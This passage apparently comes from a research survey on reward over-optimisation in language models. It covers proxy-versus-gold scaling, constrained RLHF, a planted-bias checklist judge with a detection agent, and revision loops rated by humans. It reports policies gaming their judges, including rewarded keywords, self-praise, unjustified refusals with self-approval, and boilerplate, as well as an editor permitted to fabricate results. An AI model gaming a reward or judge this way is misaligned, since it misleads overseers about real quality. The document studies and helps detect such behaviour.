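For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 and comes at about 1,400 drafts. Doubling β to 0.4 halves the peak to 0.63 and moves it to about 12 drafts. By 1,400 drafts, the proxy with β = 0.4 picks drafts no better than one chosen at random, although its own score is still rising.

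Gao and colleagues arrived at the formulas by trial and error, but they tested the best-of-n formula on new data. They chose it using results up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well.

Normally distributed errors can't produce such a rise and fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and most of β, to extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy fails on unusual texts. They attribute the gap between α and the slope of the proxy's own score to ordinary noise. Their experiments did not test this interpretation.

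β declined smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. In reinforcement learning α hardly changed, so the main effect of a larger proxy was that the gold model's score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones made no difference.

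Designers can't reuse a safe value of d from one method in the other, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the peak gold score and to fall from it. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also calculated that training a new proxy k times during reinforcement learning would add βd log k to the final gold score, if α and β stayed the same each time.

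### What later simulations confirmed and revised

These figures come from GPT-3 models and only two sizes of policy, so the exact peaks are of historical interest. The same rise and fall has appeared with newer models and methods. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), direct preference optimisation degrades similarly at high KL divergence, even though it trains no separate reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. When policies were trained with smaller judges that gave a score without reasoning first, the training score kept rising while the gold score fell.

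Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score at any n up to 8,192. This peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Increasing the comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only a quarter, so even 100 times as much data raises the peak only a little.

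Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit on the improvement over the initial policy, in a model where the quality of responses follows a normal distribution:

improvement ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence the designers allow, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. As long as K is the smaller term, the limit grows with √K, which matches the early rise that Gao and colleagues saw. Beyond that point the limit depends on the data instead of K, so designers should raise K only in proportion to the logarithm of M. The limit then stays flat as K grows, so it doesn't explain why the gold score falls.

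Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with equal accuracy on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimisation, and found weak evidence for this. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that the more accurate judge was often worse for training. Their gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model, compared pairs of short stories. Smaller judges learned to imitate it, some answering directly and others reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings.

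With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the gold Elo rating, calculated from wins in paired comparisons, peaked at 961 with the direct judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. By step 460, the policy trained with the reasoning judge had fallen to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose reasoning judge had received no special training. The direct and reasoning judges were also trained by different methods, so the experiment does not show that reasoning itself caused the harm. But a clinic that chose its judge by accuracy on a file of old replies could end up with the worse one for training.

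### A weighted sum of two scores

The experiments so far optimise a single score. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied a weighted sum of two scores, so their setup is the closest of these simulations to the composite reward R. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to supply the next line of an everyday conversation. One score, METEOR, measures how closely the line matches the wording of the real human reply, allowing for synonyms. The other, intent, is like a single checklist item, equal to 1 if a classifier puts the line in the same category as the human reply, such as a question or an instruction, and 0 otherwise. Instead of a gold model, they used the average of six other metrics, three for overlap with the human reply and three for diversity.

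The policy was first trained on each component alone, and both times the evaluation score rose and then fell. A component's proxy point is its value when the evaluation score peaks. The two components reach their proxy points at different times, so stopping the whole run early can't suit both.

Moskovitz and colleagues next fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from the two components together. It peaked at a different pair of values from the proxy points found for each component separately. They attributed this to the correlation between the components, but did not test the explanation by varying the correlation. In their later runs the targets were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, so the best policy by the evaluation score matched the human's intent less than half the time. Targets from the joint surface worked better than those from the separate runs.

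A fixed weight goes on rewarding a component after it has passed its proxy point. The constrained alternative adjusts the weights during training. It looks for a policy π and weights μ₁ and μ₂ that solve

max over π, min over μ: v₀(π) + μ₁(v₁(π) − θ₁) + μ₂(v₂(π) − θ₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the policy's expected rewards on the two components, θ₁ and θ₂ are their targets, and v₀ rewards staying close to the initial model. When a component is below its target, its weight rises and training pushes it up. When it is above, the weight falls. In one version the weight can't go below zero, so the component may still drift upwards. In the other it can become negative, and training then pushes the component back down.

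Both versions beat the best of 10 fixed-weight settings on the evaluation metric. Targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results. The version with negative weights also maintained its performance better than fixed weights did in runs three times as long, though one of its three runs became unstable.

To find the targets, the method needs the true score at least occasionally. At the clinic, doctors would have to rate replies from trial runs before the real training began. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the work with a search that adjusts the targets within a single run. The estimates can also vary, so *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) measured the proxy point several times and used the most conservative value when it applied the method to one learned reward model.

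Another problem is that a target for the average checklist pass rate doesn't specify which criteria the policy must satisfy. With the clinic's original weights, a policy held at c = 0.7 could reach the target by omitting the warning about swelling from every reply and satisfying every other criterion.

Moskovitz and colleagues chose evaluation metrics that would fall when the policy over-optimised either component, and did not intend them to model human preferences. Their results therefore show how a weighted sum can be over-optimised, but not how often this happens. The metric is also a poor measure of conversational quality. In one sample, a doctor tells a patient with a sore throat that an examination is needed, and the model has to supply the patient's answer. The line with the highest score, 0.70, is a question about whether the other person has a fever, followed by the answer "No".

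### A checklist judge with a planted bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted an error in a checklist judge instead of waiting for one to appear. In their test environment, CHERRL, the training reward is

J_biased = J_clean + αb

where J_clean is a language model's score for the response against the checklist, from 0 to 1. The bonus b is 1 if a second judge finds a particular feature in the response and 0 if not. This α is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main runs, and has nothing to do with the α in the earlier formulas. A response with the feature and a clean score of 0.5 therefore beats one without it that scores 0.9.

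Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of tasks, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct. In each run, the reward had one of four biases: for particular words, for a warm closing phrase, for praise of the response itself, or for a fixed layout. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. One policy worked the word "empower" into its answers, and another ended by inviting the reader to "feel free" to ask more. The exceptions were the tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench, perhaps because the policy produced those features too rarely to discover that they were rewarded.

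To find the onset, Wang and colleagues looked for the first step at which both the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature passed a threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. By construction, the gap is α times the share of responses that earn the bonus, and the thresholds correspond to shares of 16% to 24%. The onset therefore marks when the feature has become common, which is not necessarily when quality starts to fall.

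| Tasks | Planted bias | Onset (training step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio | Detection agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 | 75 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 | 86 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 | 383 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 | 454 |
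| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 | 482 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was among successful and unsuccessful responses in the first 60 steps, and a value above 1 means it was more common among the successful ones. Policies tended to exploit a bias sooner when its odds ratio was higher, probably because training reinforced the feature along with the good answers that contained it. This pattern is plausible, but it comes from only six runs. At the clinic, a policy would easily find a judge's bias towards friendly closing lines, since good replies often have them anyway.

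After the onset, the habit usually spread fast. In five of the six runs, its frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the format bias, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses. This layout was hard for the model to produce. When the researchers asked for each feature in a prompt, the model produced the layout 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time. A smaller bonus delayed the onset more than it slowed the spread. For the word bias on HealthBench, cutting α from 1.0 to 0.3 moved the onset from step 70 to step 133, but the rise from 20% to 60% of responses took 18 to 29 steps at every setting.

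On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the word bias raised it only to 44.4, and with the tone bias only to 43.2, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. On IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, the starting model scored 31.7, and all three policies that had exploited a bias on VerInstruct scored between 23.7 and 27.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs, the self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 of the policy trained without a planted bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge is biased in a similar way, in which case this held-out evaluation would not have revealed the problem.

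They also built an agent to detect exploitation from the training log. It is given the prompts, checklists, responses and total scores, but not the separate clean score or bonus. It compares early and late responses, hypothesises what has changed, and then searches the steps in between for the start of the change. The better of two versions flagged all six runs and cost about five cents a run. Its estimate of the onset was off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that checked sampled steps one at a time missed three of the six runs, whether or not it was given the scores.

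The agent was better at finding when the behaviour began than at naming it. For example, it described the word bias on HealthBench as growing length, and the tone bias as padding. All six test runs contained a bias that the policy had exploited, so the results do not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Limits of an appointed truth

A gold scorer is a model, so a simulation can only reveal errors that the gold scorer does not make. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they really want, for instance when a labeller prefers an answer that merely looks right. The gold judge of Raychev and colleagues agreed with readers' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but they did not compare it with readers' votes on stories written by the trained policies. Wang and colleagues checked their clean judge by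 having two of their team score responses from 24 sampled training steps. These scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the two scorers used the same checklists as the judge, so this check could not reveal anything the checklists left out.

A policy can also learn to exploit the gold scorer. Liu and colleagues trained policies with judges that reasoned before scoring, and the gold scores rose to very high levels. When they read the responses, they found that the policies had learned a pattern of unjustified refusal and self-approval that misled the gold scorer. The same pattern worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. GPT-4.1 preferred the responses of a policy with 8 billion parameters to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much stronger model, in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. If a proxy and a gold scorer share a weakness, both curves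 rise and the plot shows no over-optimisation.

The biases in CHERRL are probably simpler than natural ones. Each is either present or absent, earns a constant bonus, and appears alone. Wang and colleagues leave combinations for later work. A real judge may have several overlapping preferences that vary with the subject of the text. These would be harder for a detector to isolate, so the detection results here are likely to be optimistic. The onset steps could be too early or too late for a natural bias, which may be worth much less than half the reward scale but may also be much more common in good answers.

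## Revision loops checked by human raters and exact metrics

Other researchers have checked revision loops without treating a model's judgments as ground truth. Some asked people to rate successive versions of a text, and others chose tasks where a program can compute each version's accuracy exactly.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show clearly that a judge's scores can diverge from human ratings without any training. The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. One OpenAI model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, was both author and judge. The judge rated the essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, gave an overall rating, and suggested improvements. The author then saw the ratings and suggestions and rewrote the essay. Each essay went through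 five rewrites.

Three human raters from a team of 23 with humanities backgrounds scored each version by the same criteria. No rater saw two versions from the same sequence, so nobody could give credit just for following earlier advice.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the humans rated the original essays about equally. The judge's overall rating then climbed well above the human one and levelled off, while the human rating fell in the last version. The two sets of ratings agreed strongly only on conventions, where both kept rising. On the other three criteria, the human ratings stopped improving after the first rewrite or fell in the last few. Grammar has a more definite standard than depth or style, so this fits the idea that specific criteria are harder to over-optimise than broad ones. But all four criteria were rated out of 10, so the experiment did not test yes-or-no items.

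Pan and colleagues also had the same model score each essay without the earlier drafts and comments. These scores stayed close to the human ones, so the gap came from something in the loop and not simply from using a language model as a judge.

Pan and colleagues then varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. When both saw the same number, the judge's ratings diverged from the human ones, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suspect that an author and a judge built on the same model share blind spots, and that a shared history leads both to misread the criteria in the same way. Shared blind spots can't fully explain the gap, because the same model was not misled when it judged without the history. The judge might instead become more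 generous when it sees that the author has followed its advice, but then the gap should have persisted when the judge saw three rounds and the author saw one. With only 23 essays in each setting, the test may have missed a gap.

GPT-4 inflated its ratings less. The human ratings lagged behind the judge's for the middle versions but rose for the later ones, narrowing the gap. Pan and colleagues tested only these two models, both now several generations old. Later experiments have used much newer models, but with different tasks and designs, so they don't show whether a current model would still inflate its essay ratings in this way.

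### Rice-growing advice

Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, studied a longer revision loop, with more raters per text. Their system turned data from 28 rice fields in Japan into advice for farmers. A statistical model predicted yields from soil, weather and farming methods, and a chart showed how each factor affected the predictions. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, used this chart to write the first version of the advice (Round 0). In each of ten further rounds, it proposed extra analyses, wrote the code for them, received the results and rewrote the advice.

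Twelve crop scientists and 14 language models rated all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria. Each rater read the versions in a random order, without knowing which round they came from. The scientists' average rating rose from 3.68 at Round 0 to 4.91 at Round 3, then fell to 2.64 at Round 10.

The early gain shows in the text. At first the model recommended shallow flooding in hot periods, without giving a depth. By Round 3 it recommended a depth of 3 to 5 cm in cool periods, and protective measures if the daily maximum stayed below 22°C for more than five days. Later rounds added simulations of financial risk, classifications of fields and an assessment of whether the advice would suit other regions, and by the end the model had produced 93 charts.

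| Mean rating, from 1 to 7 | Highest | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, scientists | 4.91 (Round 3) | 2.64 |
| Overall, language models | 6.21 (Round 4) | 5.18 |
| Conciseness, scientists | 4.83 (Rounds 1 and 3) | 2.33 |
| Conciseness, language models | 5.93 (Round 0) | 5.14 |
| Cost consideration, scientists | 4.67 (Rounds 7 and 8) | 4.50 |
| Cost consideration, language models | 6.93 (Round 9) | 6.71 |

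In the scientists' ratings, cost consideration rose, conciseness fell, and the other five criteria rose and then fell. Both groups of raters gave the model more credit as it discussed economics more, although the data contained no prices or costs to support that discussion. A checklist item asking whether the advice considers costs would probably have passed because of the same discussion. Without the cost criterion, the scientists' average at Round 10 would have been about 2.3.

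The language models rated every criterion 1.4 to 2.3 points higher than the scientists did, but ranked the rounds similarly. As a panel, they chose a best round within one round of the scientists' choice on all seven criteria and on the overall average. However, the 95% confidence interval for the rank correlation on the overall average is wide (0.09 to 0.94) because there were only 11 rounds to rank.

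Individual models varied much more. Gemini 3.0 Pro came within one round of the scientists' peak on seven of the eight measures, while Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, did so on only one. Even the whole panel's scores would have been misleading if only the first and last versions had been compared. The panel's average was 5.18 at Round 10, still higher than the 4.78 at Round 0, although the scientists thought the advice had become worse.

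All 11 versions came from one run of one model. The 12 scientists measured the quality of these texts fairly precisely, but a second run might have peaked at a different round or fallen less. Yamaguchi and colleagues recommend stopping early. They call the pattern a bias–variance trade-off, by analogy with statistical models that can be too simple or fit noise. The analogy describes how quality rose and then fell, but doesn't establish the cause.

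### Table recognition

Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, used an exact metric instead of human raters. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, converted images of tables into HTML. The same model then compared its output with the image, scored it from 0 to 100 and listed up to five errors. It used the list to produce a new version, and repeated the process until each table had eight versions.

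Kim measured accuracy with TEDS, which represents two tables as trees and computes how many edits would turn one into the other. A TEDS of 1 means a perfect match with the reference table, which neither the writer nor the judge saw. On 476 tables from company reports in FinTabNet, average accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.772, with almost half of the fall coming in the first rewrite. On 272 tables from the more varied OmniDocBench, average accuracy rose by only 0.002, although 25.7% of the tables got worse and 20.6% got better.

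The judge often failed to distinguish between versions. When two versions of a table differed, it gave them the same score 49.1% of the time on FinTabNet and 37.5% on OmniDocBench. Even when their accuracy differed by at least 0.05, it tied them 42.2% and 23.6% of the time, respectively. About four in five of its scores were 95 or higher. When Kim had it score the same outputs three times, all three scores matched in only 68.6% of cases.

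Selecting the version that the judge scored highest would have gained little. On FinTabNet, choosing the earliest of the top-scoring versions gave an average accuracy 0.006 below that of the first version. Choosing the most accurate version of each table would have gained 0.019. On OmniDocBench, selecting by the judge's score gained 0.007 of a possible 0.026.

Kim then ran a control without the judge's feedback, giving the model its previous output and a general instruction to improve it. On the 99 FinTabNet tables for which both runs finished, accuracy fell by an average of 0.012 with or without the feedback. In further runs, Kim also told the model to keep the previous version unless the image clearly showed an error.

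| Condition, 99 FinTabNet tables | Mean change in accuracy | Tables that lost more than 0.10 | Rewrites that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | −0.012 | 11.1% | 54% |
| No feedback | −0.012 | 8.1% | 84% |
| No feedback, told to preserve | −0.001 | 1.0% | 89% |
| Feedback, told to preserve | −0.011 | 12.1% | 60% |

In the first two rows, feedback appears to do no harm, and Kim concludes that unrestricted rewriting was enough to cause the damage. But in the last two rows, where the model was told to preserve the table, losses were small without feedback and returned with it. Feedback may therefore do harm of its own when it leads a model to change something it would otherwise have left alone. Kim treats this comparison as exploratory, partly because some conditions produced more unreadable outputs than others. On OmniDocBench, however, the version with both feedback and the instruction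 had the highest average.

Some of the judge's complaints were mistaken. In company reports, a label such as a section name often sits in an ordinary cell of the first column. The judge flagged this as an error that obscured the table's hierarchy, and the model merged the cells into a full-width heading, which moved the table further from the reference. Kim examined 13 complaints among the tables with the largest losses, and 12 of them contradicted the reference. A reader might not mind a merged heading, so part of the measured loss reflects a difference in convention.

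The size of the average loss is also uncertain. The fall of 0.012 did not recur in later runs without feedback. In a larger rerun on all 476 FinTabNet tables, the average loss was only 0.003, but 3.6% of tables still lost more than 0.10. The instruction to preserve the table cut that share to 0.8% but did not raise average accuracy.

Kim also tried five other models as writers, on 100 tables each. One with poor first attempts gained about 0.09 from the loop, and one with good first attempts lost about 0.06. One would expect this if every rewrite both corrects errors and adds new ones, because a good first attempt has fewer errors to correct.

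### Damage from rewriting

A rise and then a fall in quality is not enough to identify over-optimisation, because rewriting can do damage by itself. Each pass gives the model another chance to drop a correct detail, change its meaning or add something unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4 never received a score for its rice advice, so it had no proxy to over-optimise, yet the quality of the advice rose and then fell as it does in the simulations. The tables got worse whether or not the model saw the judge's comments.

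Suppose each rewrite of a reply at the clinic has a 3% chance of losing any given correct point. The chance that the point is gone is about 9% after three rewrites and 26% after ten. The judge flags a lost point only if it is on the checklist, and the model then restores it. Other points stay lost, so the checklist pass rate remains high while the rest of the reply gets worse. This looks the same as over-optimisation, even though losing those points did nothing to raise the score.

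Meaning can drift in the same way. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examined whether language models make statements more certain when they rewrite them. The distortion accumulated over five successive rewrites, as the model worked from its own last version instead of the original. At the clinic, "lisinopril may be causing your cough" could become "lisinopril is causing your cough" even though no criterion required more confidence.

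Wrong feedback is another possible cause. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge that could not see the material needed to check an answer sometimes gave feedback that was worse than none, and the damage grew over repeated rounds. In the paper's tests on arithmetic and instruction following, the judge did not even see the task. A writer that follows such feedback faithfully may make the answer worse. This loop could over-optimise the judge's score, but it could also fail because the advice was bad, even if the score never rose.

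To separate these causes, an experiment has to run at least two loops from the same first drafts. In one, the model receives scores and feedback. In the other, it rewrites the same number of times under a general instruction to improve the text. People or an exact metric must then measure quality at several rounds in both loops, without knowing which version is which. The effect of scoring at round t is

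E(t) = Q₁(t) − Q₀(t)

where Q₁ is the quality in the loop with scores and Q₀ is the quality in the loop without them. If E falls while the reward is still rising, chasing the reward has begun to do harm. If quality falls equally in both loops, E stays at zero and the rewriting is to blame. Invented ratings for the clinic, on a scale from 0 to 1, show how different causes can produce similar curves.

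| Cause of the fall | With scores, rounds 0, 3 and 8 | Without scores, rounds 0, 3 and 8 | E, rounds 3 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 0.60, 0.55, 0.45 | 0.60, 0.55, 0.45 | 0, 0 |
| Over-optimisation | 0.60, 0.70, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.10, −0.10 |
| Rewriting, partly offset by feedback | 0.60, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.60, 0.55, 0.40 | 0.10, 0.15 |

In the loop with scores, the last draft is worse than the first in every row. But in the last row, removing the judge would make the replies even worse.

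Feedback usually leads to more rewriting. In Kim's runs, 54% of rewrites changed nothing when there was feedback, compared with 84% when there was none. The loop with scores could therefore do more damage just because it changes more text, so researchers should also compare versions that have changed by similar amounts. They should also have the judge score an unchanged draft several times, because a noisy judge will sometimes give the same text a higher score.

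Pan and colleagues had high-quality ratings from outside human raters, but they did not run a loop without a judge for comparison. The late fall in the human ratings might come from optimising for the judge's scores or from having GPT-3.5 revise a personal essay five times. They established that the judge's ratings became inflated, but not why the human ratings fell.

*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) includes many of the necessary comparisons. Seven language models wrote complete data science projects and revised them after grading. The models also revised their first submissions without feedback, and wrote new submissions in a single session with the full allowance for three rounds. All seven models graded the first and final submissions of every run, and each run's own grader scored both a second time.

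Feedback raised the grades on average, mostly after the first round. But grades for the same submission varied considerably, and much of the improvement one grader measured was specific to that grader. Weaker models generally failed to improve the work of stronger ones. This design can separate gains that appear in only one grader's scores from gains that also appear in others', but the graders are still models and may share a weakness.

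*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives a reason to worry about such shared weaknesses. It compared responses that a model had improved with and without user feedback. With feedback, more of the changes concerned facts, completeness or logic, and fewer concerned tone or format. A judge that compared the responses in pairs missed this and favoured changes of style. An experiment relying on this judge could make good feedback look less useful than it is, or even harmful.

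*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that revised another system's prompt to raise a judge's score. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, and the optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with a rigid block of boilerplate full of them. The score rose although the boilerplate meant nothing. Random damage from rewriting is unlikely to put those keywords in every answer, so this is good evidence of over-optimisation even without a second loop. The judge was also less reliable than it had seemed, matching human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

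### Revising papers for a model reviewer

Scientific papers are a natural test of revision loops on long texts, because authors already use language models to prepare for review. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) tested such a loop on 984 papers submitted to a large reviewing system for computational linguistics. Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, reviewed each paper and then edited it in response, for ten rounds. Each review included an overall score from 1 to 5.

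The editor worked under one of three instructions. The strictest allowed only superficial changes, such as clearer wording. The default neither prohibited nor encouraged deeper changes. The adversarial instruction was to get the paper accepted by any means, and it allowed the editor to fabricate results. Hatzel and colleagues also had the model review each unedited paper ten times.

| Score after ten rounds | Lower | Same | Higher |
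|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Superficial edits only | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| Default edits | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Fabrication allowed | 28% | 36% | 36% |

The first row shows that the score of an unedited paper rose 27% of the time. Superficial editing, in the second row, therefore increased the share of papers with a higher score by only about nine percentage points and reduced the share with a lower score by about six. Without the first row, editing would look much more effective. The average improvement was statistically significant but small, at 0.20 standard deviations by the researchers' measure. It was larger, at 0.32, for papers that human reviewers had rejected.

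Permission to fabricate gave the editor more freedom to game the judge, but the loop did not gain more as a result. The editor mostly added methodological detail and rarely used the more extreme options. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have limited how much it fabricated, or that the reviewer may have detected contradictions between the new material and other parts of the paper.

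These results show that a loop can raise a model reviewer's score somewhat, but not whether the papers got worse. No person reviewed the edited versions. The edited papers may have deserved higher scores for clearer wording, and some edits restructured papers substantially.

In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that people usually preferred the revised papers to the originals. Their system first searched for criteria that would predict how many citations a machine-learning paper would receive in its first year. It then revised each paper to raise its average score on those criteria, trying up to 120 steps and continuing from the best version so far. The researchers instructed the model to change only the presentation, and the software blocked edits to tables.

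Readers who had or were working towards a PhD in a relevant field compared 364 original papers with their revisions, without knowing which was which. Three readers judged each pair. The majority preferred the revision in 287 pairs (79%). All three preferred the revision in 174 pairs and the original in 12. So up to 120 steps of optimisation against predicted citations, an indirect proxy, still produced papers that informed readers usually preferred.

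This is the best evidence here that a long loop doesn't have to spoil a text. But it doesn't rule out over-optimisation, because the readers saw only the first and last versions. The quality could have peaked earlier and still ended above its starting point, as the language models' ratings of the rice advice did. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the model might have introduced subtle inaccuracies, which a reader comparing two long papers for overall quality could easily miss.

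They also ran the loop without the criteria, telling the model only to improve the paper's potential impact. For borderline papers, this reduced the gain in the predicted-impact score from 3.33 to 1.24. But that score came from the same criteria, so we'd expect a model given the criteria to do better on it. Readers did not compare the two kinds of revision, so their preference might be due mostly to general polishing rather than to the criteria.

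The method of editing may partly explain the contrast with the essays and tables. The model in *APRES* replaced only short passages, because earlier attempts to write out the whole paper had tended to shorten it drastically. Pan and colleagues had the author produce a complete new essay every time, and Kim's model produced a complete new table. Local edits put less correct material at risk, which may also be why Kim's instruction to preserve the table reduced severe losses. This explanation remains a guess, because no experiment has compared the two ways of editing on the same texts with human readers. The studies also differ in their models, the quality of their first drafts and whether they continued from the best version.

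### When the writer knows the checklist

A model can only work towards criteria it knows. In *REFINEBENCH*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) controlled how much of the checklist a model could see. They collected 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had about ten yes-or-no checklist items on average. GPT-4.1 judged every answer, and an answer passed only if it satisfied all of its items, so doing well on some items could not make up for failing another.

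A model had five turns to improve its answer, with either no feedback, the whole checklist, or a list of the items its previous answer had failed.

| Share of answers that pass | First turn | Fifth turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no feedback | 29.5% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown the checklist | 29.5% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told the failed items | 29.5% | 94.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no feedback | 4.7% | 4.6% |
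| Llama-3.1-70B, shown the checklist | 4.7% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, told the failed items | 4.7% | 69.7% |

The models could often make a correction when told what was wrong, but they rarely found the problem themselves. Without feedback, the scores of the 34 models that Lee and colleagues tested changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points over five turns. Repeated rewriting did little visible damage here, perhaps because the models could stop once they judged their answer satisfactory. But the checklist was the only measure of quality, so it would have missed damage to anything it didn't list.

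The same checklist items guided the revisions and were used to score them, so a pass rate of 95% does not mean that 95% of the answers were good. Repeated revision against known items can raise the pass rate whether or not the answers improve in other ways. Six experts with PhDs judged 96% of a sample of items appropriate, which suggests that satisfying them generally does improve an answer, but this doesn't show what the answers lost or left out.

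In another experiment, which comes closer to a held-out evaluation, Lee and colleagues gave the models feedback on only half of the items. The models corrected most of the problems covered by the feedback but still struggled with the rest. A loop at the clinic would probably behave similarly. Feedback about the missing warning on swelling would lead the model to add it, but would do little to fix a dosage error that no criterion covered.

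Revising an answer to improve it on one known criterion sometimes makes it worse on another. *GIER* (Dewri, 2025) gave models written descriptions of the faults they should avoid and had them score, explain and revise their own answers, usually for five rounds. In one task, a model had to select the sentences of a privacy policy that answered a user's question. The descriptions for this task covered two faults, leaving out relevant sentences and straying from the subject of the question.

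GPT-4.1's recall (the share of relevant sentences that it found) rose from 0.45 to 0.66, while its precision (the share of its chosen sentences that were relevant) fell from 0.68 to 0.53. A measure of how far the wrong sentences strayed from the subject nearly doubled, from 0.69 to 1.36, although the model was explicitly told not to stray. Three other models' scores changed in the same directions.

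A composite reward could easily hide this loss of precision. The plain average of recall and precision rose from 0.565 to 0.595, so a loop that kept the version with the higher average would have accepted the change. Whether the change is worth accepting depends on the user. Someone checking whether a company sells their data might accept a few irrelevant sentences to avoid missing the important one, but someone who wants a short answer would not. Dewri tested only 100 questions. The study also had no loop with a general instruction to improve, so we can't tell whether the descriptions of the faults caused the loss of precision or whether the models added sentences each time they revised.

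## Training experiments with checklist rewards

In a revision loop, the model often sees the checklist or the items its last draft failed. A policy in reinforcement learning sees neither and learns only from its scores. Two studies from 2026 trained models on the checklist pass rate alone, which amounts to setting w to 1 in the composite reward. In both, scores rose, but judges who did not use the training checklist thought the medical answers had become worse. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the checklists leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up the items.

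### Weak and strong judges

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own checklist. They trained one policy per subject with a weak judge and one with a strong judge, keeping all other settings the same. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects.

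The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and its verdicts never influenced the training. It graded the policy's answers against the same checklists as the training judge, so any difference in scores came from how the panel and the judge applied the criteria.

To separate real progress from mistaken credit, the researchers looked at criteria that the policy had only just begun to satisfy. They took its answers to 300 test prompts every 25 training steps. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge passes it now but failed it 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

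exploitation rate = Σ aNJ / Σ aN

The sums run over all prompts and criteria. Here a is the weight of a criterion, N is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it and 0 otherwise.

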